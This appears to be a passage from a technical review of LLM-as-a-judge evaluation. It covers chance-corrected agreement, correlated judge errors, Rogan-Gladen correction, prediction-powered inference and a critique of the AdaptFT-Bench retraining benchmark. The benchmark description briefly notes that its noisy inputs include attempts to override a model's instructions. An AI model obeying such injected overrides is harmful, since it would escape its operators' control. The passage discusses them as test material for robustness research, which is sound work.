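kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each passed its usual share of records at random. For the two native speakers, observed agreement was 414/500 = 0.828 and chance agreement was about 0.5, so their kappa was (0.828 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

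Correcting for chance agreement matters in deployment because most predictions are right. If 95 per cent of the predictions in a log are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is also 95 per cent, so the judge's kappa is 0, which better reflects its failure to find any errors.

| Judge | Agreements with the settled human label, out of 500 | Kappa |
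|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 405 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 367 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.1 | 362 | 0.45 |
| command-a-03-2025 | 349 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-3.3-8B-Instruct | 236 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 177 | −0.29 |

The best kappa, 0.62, isn't quite comparable with the 0.66 between the two people, because it measures a model's agreement with the label they settled on, not one person's agreement with the other. With only two possible answers, each disagreement must have been settled in favour of one of the two people, so on average a person agreed with the final label on 414 + 43 = 457 sentences, well above GPT-5's 405. That comparison favours the people, who helped to decide the final label, so the true gap is probably smaller than these counts suggest but larger than the kappas suggest.

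However, the GPT-5-mini judge was much cheaper than human annotators. It cost about 25 dollars for all of the roughly 74,000 candidate sentences. The annotators each took six hours for 500 sentences, and at that rate one person would have taken about 900 hours for the whole set.

Failures on particular kinds of sentence don't show up in the averages. Among the sentences that both people had approved, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B discarded every one that contained a miscellaneous entity, and GPT-OSS-120B also discarded 52 of the 71 that contained a person. A team that filtered its training data with such a judge could lose most of its examples of an entity type without seeing any sign of this in the overall kappa.

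Gemma made a different mistake by discarding all 60 sentences that correctly had no entities, apparently because it treated the absence of labels as an error. A model trained on the remaining sentences would have no examples in which the right answer is to return nothing. The main fault in the entity log of Atreja and colleagues was predicting names where there were none, and Gemma would have removed the examples needed to correct it.

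An LLM judge's agreement with people on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. Kappa for GPT-4o, the leading model in many of its tests, ranged from −0.24 on a dataset about the safety of conversations to 0.84 on one about following instructions. Newer models are more capable, but a judge still needs to be validated on the task at hand. Correlation alone is not enough for this, because a judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 reached the top tier once kappa was taken into account.

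### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge's errors do the most damage when the model it is judging makes the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. With three wrong options, the two would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. Across 71 models, they did so about 60 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

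Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the one that produced the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever both models made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of models that were more accurate. A team that scores a small model against a large model's logged responses, as in NVIDIA's distillation design, risks the same errors.

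Accurate model judges can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

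To see what this means for a retraining loop, take a two-way choice in which a deployed model and its judge are each wrong 8 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 per cent of requests. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8 per cent.

The judge would then mark 60 per cent of the deployed model's errors as correct, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent. A small model and a large judge may share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller open ones, although training a small model on a large one's answers could make them more alike.

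Part of the measured correlation may come from faulty labels, since every good judge is marked wrong on a record whose trusted label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but their judges were weaker and were wrong on more than a third of the records. For judges that are wrong on 8 per cent of records, a few bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

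Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. For n judges with an average error correlation r, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together are equivalent to about 1.4. A majority vote among those three was right 93.3 per cent of the time on one dataset, about one percentage point above their average. On another, it was right 68 per cent of the time, three points below their average.

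Votes from judges in the same model family add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among judges from the Qwen3 family. In the JudgeWEL test, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave identical verdicts on all 500 sentences, including the 95 on which they disagreed with people. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of LLM judges correlate with those of models built specifically for scoring.

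Mistakes that an LLM judge shares with the deployed model are hard to notice because neither disagreement nor low confidence flags them. Suppose a customer asks how long a replacement card will take, and the deployed model answers "time". If an LLM judge without a reference label misreads the request in the same way, the prediction passes and never enters the failure set. A second LLM judge may well agree, and if the deployed model was confident, nobody will select the record for review. People will find the error only if they check a random sample of the passes, or if a customer complains.

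A sound reference label gives some protection, because the judge no longer has to work out the answer itself. Ho and colleagues showed their judges the reference answer and looked for cases where a model passed its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. For three of the four models they tested, this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that exact match had marked wrong, and for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, in nearly 6 per cent. The test can't detect mistakes that several judges share, since it counts only cases where one judge disagrees with all the others.

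### Which way each judge errs

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of judges by type of error. They used 384 answers from five question-answering systems. People had checked these answers for factual correctness without seeing the references. For judges that give only 0 or 1, the columns below are the rates of false failures and false passes. For judges that give partial scores, they are the average score lost on correct answers and the average score given to wrong ones.

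| Judge | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 15% | 40% |
| LLM judge, pass or fail, sees the references | 20% | 3% |
| Feng and colleagues' own judge, which also sees retrieved facts | 8% | 7% |

Almost all errors from strict matching are false failures, because a wrong answer can pass only if it is identical to a reference that is itself wrong or out of date. The 82 per cent figure is specific to free text, but most errors should also be false failures for entity F1 with a pass mark of 1. In intent classification, where wording doesn't matter, a wrong reference label can cause either a false failure or a false pass.

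LLM judges are less predictable. Feng and colleagues' pass-or-fail judge was too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, found the same tendency in a judge that compared each answer with an official answer. False failures made up 10.8 per cent of all verdicts and false passes 0.9 per cent. The judge failed 37.9 per cent of the answers, so more than a quarter of the answers it failed were correct.

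Other LLM judges are too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Kappa was only 0.14. Ho and colleagues' best judge was reliable on numbers and names but too lenient on occupations. When the reference was "actor", it accepted "actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human annotator rejected. An entity recogniser that marks too long a span makes a similar mistake, and an LLM judge might accept it.

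In the most extreme case, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLM judges checked feedback on high-school students' faulty programs. The judges recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. False passes seem most likely when the judge has to work out what is wrong, as in this task, instead of comparing an output with a short reference.

A lenient judge can still produce a failure set made up mostly of correct predictions. Suppose a deployed model gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and its judge passes 96 per cent of the right answers and fails 25 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge passes 75 of the 100 errors. It fails the other 25 along with 36 correct predictions, so 36 of the 61 records marked for correction were already right.

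## How judge errors distort measured accuracy, and how to correct for them

A judge's errors bias measured accuracy unless its false failures and false passes happen to cancel. Collecting more verdicts makes the figure more stable but doesn't remove the bias, whose size depends on the judge's two error rates and the model's true accuracy. A team that knows the error rates can correct the average, but the correction doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

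### The pass rate and the true accuracy

Let a be the deployed model's true accuracy. Let Se, the judge's sensitivity, be the chance that a correct output passes, and let Sp, its specificity, be the chance that a wrong output fails. A share a of the outputs is correct, and a fraction Se of these pass. The other 1 − a are wrong, but a fraction 1 − Sp of these pass too. The pass rate is therefore

p = a·Se + (1 − a)(1 − Sp).

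Suppose Se is 0.97 and Sp is 0.90. A model with a true accuracy of 0.80 has a pass rate of 0.776 + 0.020 = 0.796, which is almost right because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the pass rate is 0.9215 + 0.005 = 0.9265, which is more than two points too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain accuracy and underrates models above it. Here the crossover is at 0.77, and even a perfect model would score only 0.97.

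For exact match on intents, Se is roughly the share of requests with a right reference label, and Sp is usually close to 1.

Solving the equation for a gives

a = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, whose errors distort estimates of how common a disease is in the same way. With a pass rate of 0.9265, the correction gives 0.8265 / 0.87 = 0.95, the true accuracy. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and wrong outputs equally often. When J is 0, the pass rate contains no information about accuracy, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

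*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. A model had labelled each pair as similar or dissimilar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so Se was 0.871 and Sp was 0.968. With these rates, the correction reduces an apparent share of 5 per cent similar pairs to about 2 per cent. Apparent shares below 3.2 per cent give a negative result, which the study replaces with zero.

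### Why a better model has a worse failure set

The failure set contains a(1 − Se) false failures and (1 − a)Sp real errors per prediction, so the share of false failures is

a(1 − Se) / (1 − p).

With the same judge as before, 1,000 predictions give the following results.

| True accuracy | Pass rate | False failures | Real errors in the failure set | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
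| 0.80 | 0.796 | 24 | 180 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.927 | 28.5 | 45 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 29.7 | 9 | 77% |

The number of false failures barely changes from one row to the next while the real errors disappear, so the judge hasn't become worse. The same trend appears in the audits of CoNLL-2003.

False passes are rarer, but at a true accuracy of 0.80, this judge would still put about five of them into a regression set of 198 records, the size Atreja and colleagues used. A better model would be rejected if it corrected three of them.

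### How a comparison can come out backwards

If the judge has the same error rates for two models, the terms with Sp cancel when one subtracts their pass rates:

p₁ − p₂ = (Se + Sp − 1)(a₁ − a₂).

The measured gap between two models is the real gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.87, a real gain of two points is measured as about 1.7. This makes small improvements harder to detect, but the better model still scores higher.

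That protection disappears when the error rates differ. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key showed which answers were actually correct. The results for biology were as follows:

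| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Se | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Sp | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 |

Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its measured accuracy was 12.7 points lower, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Fiedler estimated Se and Sp on a separate third of the questions, so they reproduce the pass rates only roughly. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, and bias towards a related model can't explain this because the judge is from the same family as Gemma 3.

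Retraining can produce the same kind of reversal, because the new model learns to repeat the judge's mistakes. If a model answers 9,800 of 10,000 requests correctly, a judge with an Se of 0.97 and an Sp of 0.90 fails 294 correct predictions and 180 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 95.3 per cent. Suppose all 294 false failures come from wrong reference labels, and the team retrains the model until it reproduces the label in all 474 failures. If its other answers stay the same, the model gains 180 right answers and loses 294. Its true accuracy falls from 98.0 to 96.9 per cent, while its pass rate rises to 100 per cent. The judge now passes every wrong answer, so its Sp for the new model is 0.

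If a model learns every label in the failure set, its true accuracy falls whenever more than half of the failures are false and have wrong labels. With these error rates, that happens when the true accuracy is above 96.8 per cent. Real retraining is less extreme, because a model seldom learns every example and some teams filter the failures first. A false failure also does less damage if it comes from an overly strict scorer, because the reference label is then also an acceptable answer.

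A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking even without any retraining. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the reference labels. Two models get the same 900 right. On the other 100, the first model gets 20 right and the second gets 60 right, so their true accuracies are 92 and 96 per cent. But each right answer to those 100 questions is marked wrong because it contradicts the judge, so the first model scores 98 per cent and the second 94.

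With more than two possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers, and the ranking reverses less completely. When Dorner and colleagues used labels from Llama 3 70B to score ten leading models on the MMLU benchmark, the ranking changed greatly but did not fully reverse.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of the outputs can still misstate a model's accuracy by up to 1 − r in either direction, and the direction can differ between two models. Even at 95 per cent agreement, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points.

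A large log can make a wrong comparison look precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems using scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge. The 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from these scores alone were very narrow, and they contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time.

### Measuring the error rates with a human audit sample

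To correct a pass rate, a team first has to measure Se and Sp by having people check some of the judge's verdicts. Suppose a team draws 200 of 3,000 logged predictions at random, and people find 190 correct and 10 wrong. The judge passed 184 of the correct ones and failed 9 of the wrong ones, so Se is estimated at 184/190 = 0.968 and Sp at 9/10 = 0.90. The Sp estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten predictions. Its exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to nearly 1.

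The corrected accuracy inherits this uncertainty. If the audit contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs, and the log contains n other verdicts, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + a²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − a)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term comes from the limited size of the log and the other two from the limited size of the audit, so a larger log shrinks only the first. A small J magnifies all three. In Fiedler's biology test, where J was 0.094 for Gemma 3, the interval for the model's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 1.

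In the example with 200 audited predictions, a true accuracy of 0.95, an Se of 0.97 and an Sp of 0.90, the corrected accuracy has a 95 per cent interval of about ±3.1 percentage points. If the team ignored the judge and reported only that people found 190 of the 200 predictions correct, the interval would be ±3.0 points. The other 2,800 verdicts therefore don't make the estimate more precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If Se and Sp are equal and the log is unlimited, both must exceed about 0.85 for a model that is right half the time, and about 0.96 for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. None of seven LLM judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

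The mix of outputs in the audit also matters. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)],

which in the example means about 25 wrong and 175 correct predictions instead of 10 and 190. The difficulty is that nobody knows which predictions are wrong before people have marked them. Drawing extra records from the failure set would yield more wrong predictions, but it would also overrepresent false failures and make Se look too low. The team would have to weight the records to undo this. The same objection applies to using corrections from a review queue that contains mainly low-confidence predictions.

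### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the audit avoids estimating Se and Sp. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which measures the judge's average error on the audited records and adds it back to the pass rate. With the same 3,000 predictions, it works like this:

1. Calculate the pass rate on the 2,800 unaudited predictions. Suppose it is 0.927.

2. For each of the 200 audited predictions, subtract the judge's verdict from the human one, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The result is +1 for each of the 6 false failures, −1 for the single false pass, and 0 for the other 193.

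3. Average these differences: (6 − 1)/200 = 0.025. This average is called the rectifier.

4. Add the rectifier to the pass rate: 0.927 + 0.025 = 0.952.

5. Calculate the variance by adding two parts, the variance of the verdicts divided by 2,800 and the variance of the differences divided by 200. The second part is small if the judge and the people usually agree.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that the team chose the audited records at random from the same traffic. But a poor judge can make it less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

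estimate = human average in the audit + λ × (pass rate in the log − pass rate in the audit).

At λ = 0, the formula doesn't use the judge's verdicts, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the human labels, which the team can estimate from the audit. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.57. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% interval, in percentage points |
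|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±3.0 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 |
| The same with the best weight | ±2.2 |

These figures use large-sample formulas, which are only approximate when an audit contains ten wrong predictions. Their order is expected, however, because Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples, if the audit is a random sample of the same traffic. The discouraging result on Chatbot Arena is therefore due partly to the weakness of the correction that Lee and colleagues chose, not only to the judges.

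### How many human labels a judge can save

Even the best method has a limit. Gao and colleagues show that, with a very large log, the share of human labels a judge saves is approximately the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. When both are pass or fail, this is

ρ² = a(1 − a)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [p(1 − p)].

In the running example, ρ² is 0.53, so 200 human labels plus an unlimited number of verdicts would be as informative as about 420 human labels. The judge would therefore save about half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with a random audit of this kind unless it also uses information about the individual inputs.

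They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, no matter how many verdicts a team collects. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the gain stayed below this limit except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A judge can have high agreement with people without reducing the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a judge passes 95 per cent of its predictions at random, the judge agrees with people on 90.5 per cent of them, but ρ² is 0.

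Teams that deploy small models may do better than the factor of two, because a large judge can be much more accurate than the model it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the upper limit rises from two to four. Retraining reduces this advantage, since each improvement brings the model's accuracy closer to the judge's.

A weak judge can improve the estimate very little, as von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues found in *The RAT* (2026). They studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. A system behaved properly if it answered correctly when the documents contained the necessary information and declined to answer when they did not. With 200 labelled examples, the 95 per cent interval for the share of proper behaviour was 0.094 wide. Adding 500 examples judged by GPT-4o-mini narrowed it to 0.084, and adding 5,000 narrowed it to 0.080. The average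 error of the estimate stayed at about 0.017.

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so about 75 more human labels would have narrowed it as much as the 5,000 judged examples did. For the accuracy of the answers alone, the interval shrank from 0.125 to 0.115, as it would have with about 35 more human labels. The judge passed 88 per cent of the correct answers but also 43 per cent of the wrong ones. With these rates and the model's accuracy of about 30 per cent, the formula for ρ² predicts a 17 per cent drop in variance, close to the 15 per cent that the interval widths imply.

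The judge may have been better than these error rates suggest. Von Däniken and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the dataset's reference answer, without adjusting for capital letters or articles. Some of the judge's apparent false passes may therefore have been correct answers in different words.

A team can calculate in advance how many human labels an audit needs to detect a given effect, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that planners who treat predicted labels as real ones will choose too small a sample.

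### Why a retrained model needs its own audit

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure Se and Sp once and reuse them for every later version of its model. Fiedler's experiment shows that this can make comparisons between models less accurate. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the estimated gap is the difference in their pass rates divided by J. In the biology test, the measured gap was −0.127 and J, estimated from Qwen's answers, was 0.382, so the corrected gap was about −0.33. The true gap was +0.048. Dividing by a positive J couldn't correct the sign, and it more than doubled the error.

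Auditing the two models separately helped only partly. Rogan and Gladen's correction gave a gap of −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to be useful. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference gave a gap of +0.142, which had the correct sign, but its interval, from +0.090 to +0.195, did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing an audit, but a shared audit can mislead even when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still made Gemma 3 appear 8.9 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero.

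An uncorrected comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models' accuracies at about 72 and 70 per cent, when the true figures were 33 and 31. The errors cancelled, so the gap between the models was almost exactly right. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report the corrected comparison together with Se, Sp and J for each model, their confidence intervals and the size of the audit.

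Auditing both models on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. On six translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of prediction-powered comparisons by an average of 11 to 167 per cent, depending on the dataset. They also found that the usual significance test can report too many false differences when the audit is small. A permutation test, which compares the result with results from random sign changes, was more reliable but missed more real differences.

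Running the old and new versions of an intent classifier on the same requests can make the judge unnecessary. When both predict the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the request doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 80 of 3,000 requests, people only have to mark those 80 to find the exact difference on the whole log. This works less well for long generated answers, which are rarely identical.

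### What happens when traffic shifts after the audit

An audit describes the traffic it was drawn from. Suppose a team audits its model when the accuracy is 0.95 and the pass rate is 0.9265, so the rectifier is 0.0235. Later, customers ask harder questions, and accuracy falls to 0.80. If Se and Sp are still 0.97 and 0.90, the new pass rate is 0.796. Adding the old rectifier gives 0.82, which is two points too high. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives exactly 0.80, because it adjusts the new pass rate using only the two error rates, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger variance.

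However, a shift in traffic often changes the judge's error rates too. Suppose the judge passes 99 per cent of correct predictions on ordinary requests but only 70 per cent on a certain kind of request, perhaps because two intents overlap. If that kind makes up 7 per cent of the correct predictions, Se is 0.97. If its share grows to 27 per cent, Se falls to 0.91. A model whose true accuracy is still 0.95 then has a pass rate of 0.871. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an accuracy of 0.89, so the team might retrain a model that hasn't got worse.

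Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of request would reduce this problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimation method that allows error rates to vary between groups of outputs. But each group then needs enough audited records, and an old audit has none for an intent that customers have only just begun to use.

Replacing the judge also invalidates the old error rates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats this as a measurement flaw, since the score can change while the model's outputs stay the same. This case is the easiest to fix. The human labels are still valid, so the team only has to run the new judge on the audited outputs and recalculate Se and Sp.

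### Estimating accuracy without any human labels

The pass rate alone can't determine a model's accuracy, because the equation has three unknowns. A pass rate of 0.9265 fits an accuracy of 0.95 if Se is 0.97 and Sp is 0.90. It also fits an accuracy of 0.88 if the judge passes every correct prediction and 39 per cent of the wrong ones. Any estimate made without human labels therefore has to rely on an assumption.

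A common assumption is that the model's confidence is accurate, so that predictions with 0.9 confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. If so, the average confidence over a log equals the expected accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that monitoring methods without labels need an assumption of this kind to guarantee a low rate of false alarms. Average confidence overstates the accuracy of an overconfident model, such as the entity model of Atreja and colleagues.

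A team could instead compare several judges and infer their error rates from how often they disagree. The simplest versions assume that judges err independently. Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors among leading models, and judges that share mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

Other methods only try to detect whether a model has got worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that tracks disagreement between models and is meant to ignore harmless changes in the data. The proof that it detects real deterioration holds only under certain assumptions about how the data have changed, which a team can't easily check without labelling some of the new data.

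Correcting for a known judge bias, such as a preference for long answers, is also risky without labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on machine-written summaries, where people also tended to rate longer texts higher. The share of the best summaries that the judge identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43 because the correction removed a partly justified preference.

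A few human labels make most of these assumptions unnecessary. The risk-monitoring method uses predicted labels for most of the traffic, corrects them with a small labelled sample, and raises an alarm when the estimated error becomes too high. After a shift, this works only if some of the labels come from the new traffic, so a team would need to keep auditing a small random sample for as long as the model is in use.

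## Experiments that retrain models on automatic verdicts

Retraining on a judge's verdicts can lower a model's true accuracy while its pass rate rises. Few experiments show how often this happens, because they rarely change the verdicts alone. AdaptFT-Bench, the test closest to a real retraining loop, changes the inputs, the labels and the training procedure together. Studies of models that retrain on their own predictions isolate the effect of wrong labels better, though most cover tasks other than predicting intents and entities.

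### How AdaptFT-Bench works

Atreja and colleagues built AdaptFT-Bench to test whether their agent can improve a deployed model when its logs contain bad data. The benchmark has seven synthetic logs, made from public datasets, that cover school mathematics (GSM8K, with two different models), science questions (ARC-Challenge), trivia (TriviaQA), Python programming (HumanEval), and summaries of news stories and chats (XSum and SAMSum). None involves intent classification or entity recognition.

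A program adds noise to the benchmark inputs. Some noise is fixable, such as a typo that leaves the question and its answer intact. Other noise is harmful because it changes or destroys the question. In one mathematics problem, "bought" became "didn't buy", but the stored answer was still based on the purchase. Harmful inputs also include false premises, gibberish and attempts to override the model's instructions.

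The logs arrive in three stages, and the share of harmful inputs rises from 15 to 25 to 40 per cent. After each stage, the agent and a simpler baseline retrain their models. The test set combines 30 per cent of the logs from all three stages, so every version of a model is scored on the same data.

The agent leaves out the harmful inputs and uses the fixable noise to build contrasting examples. It may train twice per stage, and it keeps the old version if the new one scores worse. The baseline, called naive retraining, trains once per stage on everything and always deploys the result. Its labels are also worse. About 30 per cent of the noisy failures get no correction, so the model trains on its own wrong answers. About half of the harmful inputs get a wrong correction, and roughly a fifth get a right one by chance. Clean inputs always have the right label.

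### The 43-point gap

Naive retraining lowered the score on TriviaQA by less than one point. The paper's abstract describes it as degrading "by up to 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between the two systems there: the agent's model scored 76.1 and the baseline's 33.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for XSum and SAMSum, where scores measure how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary.

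| Log | Naive, before noise | Naive, final | Agent, before noise | Agent, final | Gap before noise | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 71.6 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 19.8 | 14.5 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.9 | 55.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 34.0 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
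| XSum | 10.9 | 6.5 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| SAMSum | 21.7 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

On TriviaQA, 39.5 points of the 43-point gap existed before any noisy logs were used. On ARC-Challenge, 21.3 points of the 22.6-point gap did, and naive retraining then raised the score. The two GSM8K logs are the only ones where most of the gap opened after the noise began. On the others, most of the gap reflects how each system trained its first model on clean data.

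Naive retraining did the clearest damage to the Qwen model on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 71.6 to 62.6 per cent at the first stage, when 15 per cent of inputs were harmful. With about 400 test questions, a nine-point fall is unlikely to be sampling error. But accuracy then rose slightly, to 63.3 and 64.7 per cent, as the harmful share grew to 25 and 40 per cent. If bad data alone caused the damage, more of it should have lowered accuracy further.

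Part of the fall may come from the rule that the baseline must deploy every model it trains, since training can hurt a model even without added noise. In a separate experiment on clean ARC-Challenge data, the agent's first attempt lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy from 91.7 to 87.8 per cent, and later attempts raised it to 93.3. The naive baseline would have deployed the first attempt. A fairer comparison would allow the baseline as many attempts as the agent and let it keep an older version, so that only the data differed.

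The agent may also have had help spotting harmful inputs. An example query in the paper sorts failures by a field that lists the noise added to each input. If the agent could read that field during the benchmark, its filtering was much easier than it would be on customer traffic, which has no such field.

The agent's TriviaQA score is hard to explain. On a clean version of the task, the agent's best Llama model reached 48.6 per cent, and the agent attributed 89 per cent of the failures to facts the model did not know. On the noisy logs, the first version scored 73.5. Atreja and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores because the tests differ, but they don't explain why the noisy test was so much easier when noise should make a test harder.

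AdaptFT-Bench shows that a careful system with several advantages beats a careless one. No version of the experiment changes only the verdicts, so the results cannot show how much damage wrong verdicts do.

### What happens when every correction is right

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating inputs from labels. Atreja and colleagues gave every training example, including the harmful ones, a perfect correction and tested the resulting GSM8K models on 572 examples. Judging from the scores, about 327 of these were noisy and 245 were clean.

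| Training data | All | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 |
| Everything, 40% harmful | 64.4 | 55.1 | 76.9 |
| Everything, 60% harmful | 64.3 | 56.0 | 75.2 |
| Everything, plus random clean examples | 68.5 | 58.6 | 81.7 |
| Clean data only | 71.2 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| The agent's selection | 72.2 | 61.7 | 86.2 |

Training on all the data, with correct labels, beat the base model by 7.8 points. Training on only the clean data added another 6.8 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about ±5.4. Because the labels were correct, this difference must come from the inputs or from the size and mix of the training sets, which the paper does not report. Training on correct answers to garbled problems apparently does little to help a model solve ordinary ones. Even a team with a perfect judge would therefore need to decide which inputs belong in the training data.

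The agent's lead over clean data is much weaker evidence. The one-point lead on 572 examples amounts to six answers, 413 correct against 407. If the two test results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be ±5.2 points. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but even so the lead would be statistically significant only if the agent's model were right on six questions that the other got wrong, and never the reverse. If the split were seven to one instead, the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.07. Two separately trained models with an accuracy near 72 per cent almost certainly differ on far more questions than that.

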